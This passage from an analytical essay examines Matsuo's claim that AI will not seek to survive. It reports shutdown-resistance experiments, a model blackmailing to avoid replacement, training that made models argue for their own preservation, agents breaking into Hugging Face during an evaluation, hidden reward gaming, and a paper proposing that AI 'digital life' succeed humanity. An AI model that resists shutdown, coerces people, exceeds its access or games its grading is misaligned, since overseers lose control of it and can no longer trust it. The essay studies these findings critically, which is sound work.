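| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

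Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't verify them, and none when it could. It also ignored almost every fake one. Some apparent resistance may therefore be sensible caution about unverified requests.

The tests have a large gap because Biyani and colleagues measured only what a model does after it receives a request. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

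### Three explanations

The models may infer from their task that they need to keep running. This would be instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it fits the shutdown tests well. In DeepMind's test, resistance disappeared when the shutdown came after the work. In the main ShutdownMod trials, non-compliance was lowest in all three sets of recordings when the models were told that the task had been cancelled, which removed the reason to continue. The models' own explanations also support this interpretation, though they may not be reliable. When Kimi was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Depending on the set of recordings, between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant responses put the task first. None of the main categories of stated reasons was about survival.

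If this explanation is right, Matsuo can still claim that people would have to put a survival drive in on purpose, but he can't infer much safety from that, because a task is enough to make a model resist. In the comments under DeepMind's post, one of the researchers and a critic argued about how much this matters. The researcher distinguished a model that resists because of its particular job from one that training has made self-preserving in general, and said the first could be kept safe by telling it in plain language that shutdown always comes first. The critic replied that the distinction hardly matters, since a model that rediscovers the same reason in every new task will behave much like one with a permanent drive. The critic also expected developers to run out of patches as models got better at long tasks. So far the evidence favours the researcher on shutdown itself, where clear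 instructions work very well, but it is less informative about other things a model might find useful that nobody thought to forbid.

Imitation is a better explanation of the blackmail. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about wanting to live, including stories in which a computer wants to. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and concluded that it mostly hadn't. They think safety training had concentrated on ordinary chat, so when Claude was acting as an agent in a crisis, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

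They tested the idea by training an experimental model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on fiction about AIs that behave well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Across three scenarios, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.

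Training text can also have the opposite effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short answers that treated the models' continued operation as worth preserving. For example, when asked whether it was alive, a model would say that it wasn't biologically alive and then explain what would be lost if it were shut down. When the researchers then tested the models on 36 scenarios about shutdown and replacement, the training carried over, and the models argued for their own preservation.

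This counts against the claim that drives must be put in on purpose. Anthropic did not decide that Claude should fight for its life, but Claude picked up something that looked like a survival drive from its training text. Matsuo's ethics committee had blamed *The Terminator* and similar films for the public's fear of AI, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction also taught Claude to act as if it wanted to survive. The historical reading of Matsuo's third step still has some support, since the wish to live did begin with creatures that evolved, although it did not remain limited to them.

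The remaining explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks, and finishing becomes a habit they follow whether or not they have reasoned about it. In 77% of the failures in the ShutdownMod runs without a signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. That looks more like habit than calculation, although silence is weak evidence about motives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. Dragan and Popa likewise say that in rare cases during training, Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading.

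A habit of this kind could be a drive in the full sense, but a drive to finish or to score well, with survival still only a means to that. Developers can create one without intending to. Dragan and Popa give an example of how easily training can go wrong. In one run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

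These explanations are compatible. Reasoning from the task, with some contribution from habit, probably explains most of the shutdown test results, while imitation probably explains the blackmail. Only reasoning from the task is consistent with Matsuo's claim about drives.

### Whether any of this is wanting

The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argues that people who see a will to survive in these experiments are mistaking generated text for evidence of desire. It mainly criticizes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to avoid replacement and said it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay traces the story to an experiment in which the researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and said nothing else mattered. Hinton defended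 his reading by citing instrumental convergence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources first.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gave the essay an argument much like Matsuo's, but he explains better why life should matter. A living body is precarious because its parts depend on one another and on matter and energy from outside. It has to keep acting well or it will fall apart, and that is why things matter to it. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether the chatbot holds together. Di Paolo concludes that survival can't begin as a subgoal, because a system that really cared would put existing ahead of the user's request. His argument also applies to the mule, which has a body to maintain.

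Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but the essay is wrong to conclude from this that there is no reason to fear AIs tricking people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to. Palisade told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown, and it resisted 72% of the time. Mitchell is more careful, saying that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

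### AI that helps build AI

Matsuo's reassurance also had a premise about ability, that self-designing AI was far off and researchers lacked even the first clue to it.

Google DeepMind gave two different accounts in late 2026 of how much AI was speeding up its progress. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts could be true if progress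 would have slowed without AI's help.

On either account, researchers now have considerably more than a first clue, though they don't yet have an AI that designs itself if people must still guide most of the changes. AI already helps with more than code. When Anthropic set out to train its models not to blackmail, Claude drafted the practice dilemmas and then rewrote the model answers to fit the values Anthropic had set. Without that rewrite, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

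## The argument in Japan and in Matsuo's later work

By the time researchers were testing whether models resist shutdown, Matsuo had become a prominent adviser to the Japanese government. He has chaired its AI Strategy Council since 2023 and a study group on AI rules since 2024, according to the career summary in his slides, *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("Latest trends in AI and building its ecosystem"; Matsuo, 2025). On 2 June 2025 he chaired a half-hour council meeting attended by Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, according to the minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, 2025). Two days later the government promulgated Japan's AI Act. That September he chaired the first meeting of an expert panel on AI strategy, and he was still its chair at the sixth, on 26 June 2026. He has also headed the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and been an outside director of SoftBank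 Group since 2019, according to his biography for *The Future of Life* (Nobel Prize, 2025), a public event in Tokyo.

These posts show that the government values Matsuo's advice, but they don't show that his argument about life has shaped any policy. The argument is more likely to have had influence through the 2016 paper by the ethics committee he chaired, because a copy went to a Cabinet Office panel on AI and society.

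### The ethics committee's 2016 paper

Nine people signed the paper: six academics, a science-fiction novelist, a businessman and a science writer. A note describes its contents as opinions the committee had more or less agreed on, so they aren't Matsuo's alone.

Matsuo and colleagues showed that researchers abroad were as impatient with the idea that AI itself is a risk as most of the committee's own specialists were. Toby Walsh, who edited a leading AI journal, had given a talk called "Singularity may never be near". Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The committee cited LeCun and Bengio's remark about evolution to support the claim that machines lack a desire to survive.

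Yet the committee found the Google researchers' work on badly specified goals convincing. They had sorted accidents by cause. A designer may write down the wrong goal, so that the system does damage while pursuing it or exploits a loophole to earn the reward. The designer may know the right goal but find it impractical to check the system's work more than occasionally. Or the system may have too little experience, and so try something reckless or misjudge a situation its training didn't cover.

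In a footnote on the damage an AI can do while pursuing a goal, the committee explains that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates the same problem. So it took a small accident seriously and regarded the famous catastrophe as a case of the same fault, even though most of its specialists rejected the risk from AI itself.

The two positions are consistent if the disagreement was about AI's abilities. The paperclip maximiser has no desire to survive for its own sake, so the lack of such a desire can't be what makes it unrealistic. The committee found a self-improving AI unrealistic, which nobody yet knew how to build. Ng's joke also depends on timing, since Mars has no population problem because nobody lives there yet. The committee's reassurance therefore depended more on AI's abilities in 2016 than on its nature.

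Matsuo and colleagues then turned to the risk from people, which they considered more realistic and more urgent. One example was from July 2016, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The committee also worried about software that influences people's emotions and decisions. It described men who had fallen in love with Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot, and asked whether sellers should be allowed to use a presentation they know will make a particular person buy something.

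This turn follows naturally from Matsuo's view that people supply a machine's goals. But people also supply the wrong goals that the Google researchers worried about, so risks from AI and risks from its makers are less distinct than the paper's headings suggest.

The committee had published a draft code of ethics in June 2016, with ten articles for researchers covering honesty, fairness, privacy and other matters. By April 2017 the code had a ninth article under which AI itself should in future follow the same principles as AI researchers, as Hiroshi Yamakawa explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Matsuo's book had put the ethics of the people who make and use AI first, and the code still mostly did, but the new article allowed for machines whose own conduct would matter.

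### Kurihara and Nishigaki

Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, describes present-day AI much as Matsuo does, as a tool like the pocket calculator, but he wants the next kind to be different. His article *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What the fear of AI really is, and how people and AI can live together"), from around 2021, distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones by who holds the goal. A washing machine's goal belongs to its manufacturer. An autonomous machine holds the goal it was given, works out for itself how to pursue it, and learns new behaviour as it goes. By this test, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog AIBO are only automatic, even if they look wilful.

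Kurihara thinks AI needs this kind of autonomy to live alongside people, because data collected in advance can't cover every situation. He accepts that such machines will be harder to control and says they must never rewrite their own goals. His autonomous AI would still lack will in Matsuo's sense, because someone else sets its goal. But a machine that finds its own way to a goal in unfamiliar surroundings is the kind that could discover a reason to stop people from switching it off.

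Kurihara doesn't think tools are safe either, and his example is the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. Suppose nearly every trading program will sell heavily if prices fall past some threshold, and a few will also sell if words like "terrorism" flood Twitter. When those few sell, the price drops, and the drop triggers the rest, even though each program has done exactly what its maker intended. He then asks his readers to imagine the same thing happening with armed drones. Matsuo's argument doesn't cover this kind of danger, because the programs have no will of their own and don't need one to cause a crash.

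The information scholar Toru Nishigaki makes a distinction between living things and machines that is similar to Matsuo's. As Yamamoto explains in a review of Nishigaki's 2018 book *AI Genron*, people set a machine's rules, and an observer can in principle inspect them, whereas a living thing changes its own rules as it adapts. It also changes how it changes them, which nobody can fully observe or predict from outside. Nishigaki takes this distinction from theories of living things as systems that create themselves, so his agreement with Matsuo isn't evidence that Matsuo influenced him.

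Nishigaki also goes further than Matsuo by denying that AI will ever have a mind or surpass human intelligence. Matsuo argued that AI could surpass us and still want nothing. Kurihara's autonomous AI wouldn't be autonomous by Nishigaki's standard, because people would have written its learning rules.

Even if Nishigaki is right about minds, that does little to show that AI is safe, because the coffee machine that disables its own switch is also following rules somebody else gave it. Nishigaki thinks the danger in AI comes from its owners. He fears they will present the machine as an independent agent and its output as an oracle, and so escape responsibility when it does harm. He would rather build machines that amplify human intelligence. Like Matsuo's committee, he worries chiefly about people, though he trusts the industry much less than the committee does.

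### Whether Japan fears AI less

People often use culture to explain Japanese attitudes to AI. Yamakawa, then director of an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, gave a version of this explanation in his 2017 interview, though he first said that people everywhere have more in common than not. He pointed to the traditional belief that spirits, or *kami*, live in all things, which blurs the boundaries between people, other living things and robots. Accordingly, robot characters such as Astro Boy and Doraemon live among humans in Japanese comics and cartoons.

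This may explain why the cartoons look as they do, but it is weaker as a claim about fear. The Cabinet Office says on its page about the AI Act that many Japanese are anxious about the risks of AI, and gives this as part of the background to the law. Matsuo's committee was also responding to public fear of AI. Kurihara mentions that people were divided when a computer-generated version of Hibari Misora, a singer who died in 1989, performed on the national broadcaster's New Year's Eve show in 2019.

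So Japan is not simply at ease with AI. But none of this evidence settles whether Japan fears AI less than other countries do. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in several countries the same questions, then separate the effect of belief in spirits from the effects of other factors, such as a shrinking workforce.

The cultural explanation is also hard to reconcile with Matsuo's argument. He reassures people by sharply distinguishing living things from machines, a distinction that Yamakawa says Japanese tradition blurs. Someone who felt that a robot had a spirit would presumably take little comfort from hearing that it wasn't alive.

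### Handing over to digital life

In 2023 Matsuo co-wrote a paper that seems to reverse the argument of his book. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity hand over its rule of technology to a society of AI systems, which they call digital life. They submitted the paper to a Japanese preprint server on 26 February, and the server published it on 7 March.

They define life as something that stays stable in a universe tending towards disorder, by using energy to repair and copy its own structure. This is close to how Matsuo used the word earlier, but they now apply it to future machines too. They take the shared goal of all life to be the "survival of information". They admit that this doesn't follow from their definition, and adopt it partly because they see no better candidate.

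They also suggest that evolution reached this goal through instrumental convergence. In Matsuo's book, creatures want to survive because they are alive. Here survival comes first as something useful for nearly any purpose, and life pursues it for that reason. (Natural selection seems a simpler explanation, since evolution has no final goal for survival to serve.)

Yamakawa and Matsuo's discussion of control bears most directly on the old argument. They write that even if people give advanced AI goals that serve human welfare, it will probably become more concerned with its own survival over time. One reason is that a very intelligent system with a goal it can never finish will come to pursue survival as a means to that goal. The other is that it will learn to interfere with the goals people set. Their example is a machine that reads its reward from a display through a camera and covers the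 display with a piece of paper showing a better number.

These reasons don't support each other as well as the paper implies. A machine that protects itself so that it can keep serving people still has its original goal, and Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence gives it a reason to keep its final goals unchanged. The machine with the piece of paper goes wrong in a different way, by finding that it can get the reward without doing the work. It would then have a reason to protect the piece of paper, and therefore itself. This could plausibly lead to the behaviour they predict, but it depends on how people build the reward, not on intelligence alone.

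Yamakawa and Matsuo argue for a handover because of what they see as humans' failings as rulers. They say technology has made the world small and weapons strong, while people still compete for finite resources as other animals do. People also can't quickly redesign their own brains, because children resemble their parents. Yamakawa and Matsuo divide these difficulties into 17 linked problems and argue that being digital would solve them. Digital beings could design offspring unlike themselves, share those designs with everyone, communicate more reliably, and save themselves as data when nobody needed them.

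Yamakawa and Matsuo say that intelligent animals cling to life partly because nobody can restart a dead one. A digital being could be saved and woken later, so it would rarely need to keep running. This weakens their own prediction that AI will care more and more about survival. But a pause only seems harmless to a machine that expects someone to wake it, unaltered, while its goal is still within reach. A machine meant to make coffee for breakfast would fail if it were paused until noon or changed to make tea instead.

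To keep the peace among digital beings, they propose a system in which each one derives its own aims from a common goal and checks that the others are doing the same. Their objection to human control also applies to this plan. If a clever enough machine will tamper with any goal people give it, it's hard to see why it would leave the common goal alone. Mutual monitoring might help, but humans could perhaps use monitoring too.

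Yamakawa and Matsuo would like a gentle transition. At first people and machines would live alongside each other under a system of property rights. Later the machines would protect people discreetly, and finally succeed them, as children succeed their parents. Digital copies of human minds and culture would represent humanity as long as they remained useful to digital society. Yamakawa and Matsuo concede that nobody could guarantee the machines would keep their original values, and that people may dislike a future in which only human-like patterns remain. They offer the plan as a possible second-best option, in case humans exhaust their resources, can't stop fighting, or lose control to AI anyway.

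### How far Matsuo has changed his mind

The handover idea seems to be much more Yamakawa's than Matsuo's. Yamakawa was already saying in 2017 that people might come to value the survival of intelligence above that of the human race. He is the first and corresponding author of the 2023 paper, and he developed the work further in 2024 as sole author. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa (2024) reports that the original paper's journal submission was later withdrawn and that he reworked its first half for a conference. The new version drops the call for humans to step aside and presents digital society as a possible support for human society, but it keeps the prediction that AI will grow more concerned with its survival.

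Still, Matsuo co-authored the 2023 paper, which is hard to reconcile with telling people not to worry, though easier to reconcile with his premises. In 2016 he had said that AI would not *suddenly* acquire a living thing's desires when it passed some level of intelligence. The 2023 paper describes a gradual change, which happens at least partly because survival is useful for other goals. He could consistently hold both views, but he could not then infer that AI won't try to take over because it isn't alive. Co-authors don't always endorse every sentence, so the paper is better evidence that Matsuo took this possibility seriously by 2023 than that he had retracted his argument.

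### What AI would need to keep itself going

Matsuo's other claim, that nobody knows how to make a machine that maintains and reproduces itself, has lasted better. Yamakawa and Matsuo repeated it in 2023. They write that maintaining digital systems without human help would be entirely impossible. They also write that a machine able to copy itself completely might have to be the size of a factory, because chips come from huge factories. They suggest that such a machine might be easier to build in space.

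In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to keep its own hardware and power supply going without people. They include self-repair, spare parts, energy, mining and refining materials, and self-replication, along with several kinds of learning and ethical judgment. He considers how hard each would be to achieve with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

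Yamakawa concludes that the whole set of technologies would probably take more than a century without human help, and could take much less with it. This estimate is much weaker than his list of technologies, because he got it by asking chatbots to rate each one from 1 to 5. In four of the five runs, less human help made everything harder. In the fifth, a second run with Google's Gemini, the order reversed and AI alone in space did best, with most of the technologies only decades away. Yamakawa suggests this might be true because space has plentiful sunlight and no regulation. A simpler explanation is that the method is unreliable, and he warns readers not to trust the predictions much.

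Matsuo's remarks on the pace of research are more useful. AI can speed up research on learning methods because that work happens inside computers, and each improvement can help with the next. But a faster computer doesn't make a furnace heat up sooner or a bearing wear out faster in a durability test. So AI could become far more intelligent than people long before it could run a chip factory alone. This forecast applies Matsuo's distinction between intelligence and life to engineering.

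AI's dependence on humans protects people from some dangers more than others. An AI that needs humans to generate its electricity has a strong reason not to kill them all. Yamakawa hopes this dependence could support a bargain in which people provide physical work and AI provides knowledge, and he notes that humans might deliberately delay self-sustaining AI to keep their leverage. But he also recognizes that an AI intent on surviving might resist the delay or force people to work for it.

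Matsuo's book was about conquest, and conquerors have usually needed the people they conquered to grow food and pay taxes. A machine that can't maintain itself has less reason to exterminate people than a self-sustaining one, but it may have more reason to control them.
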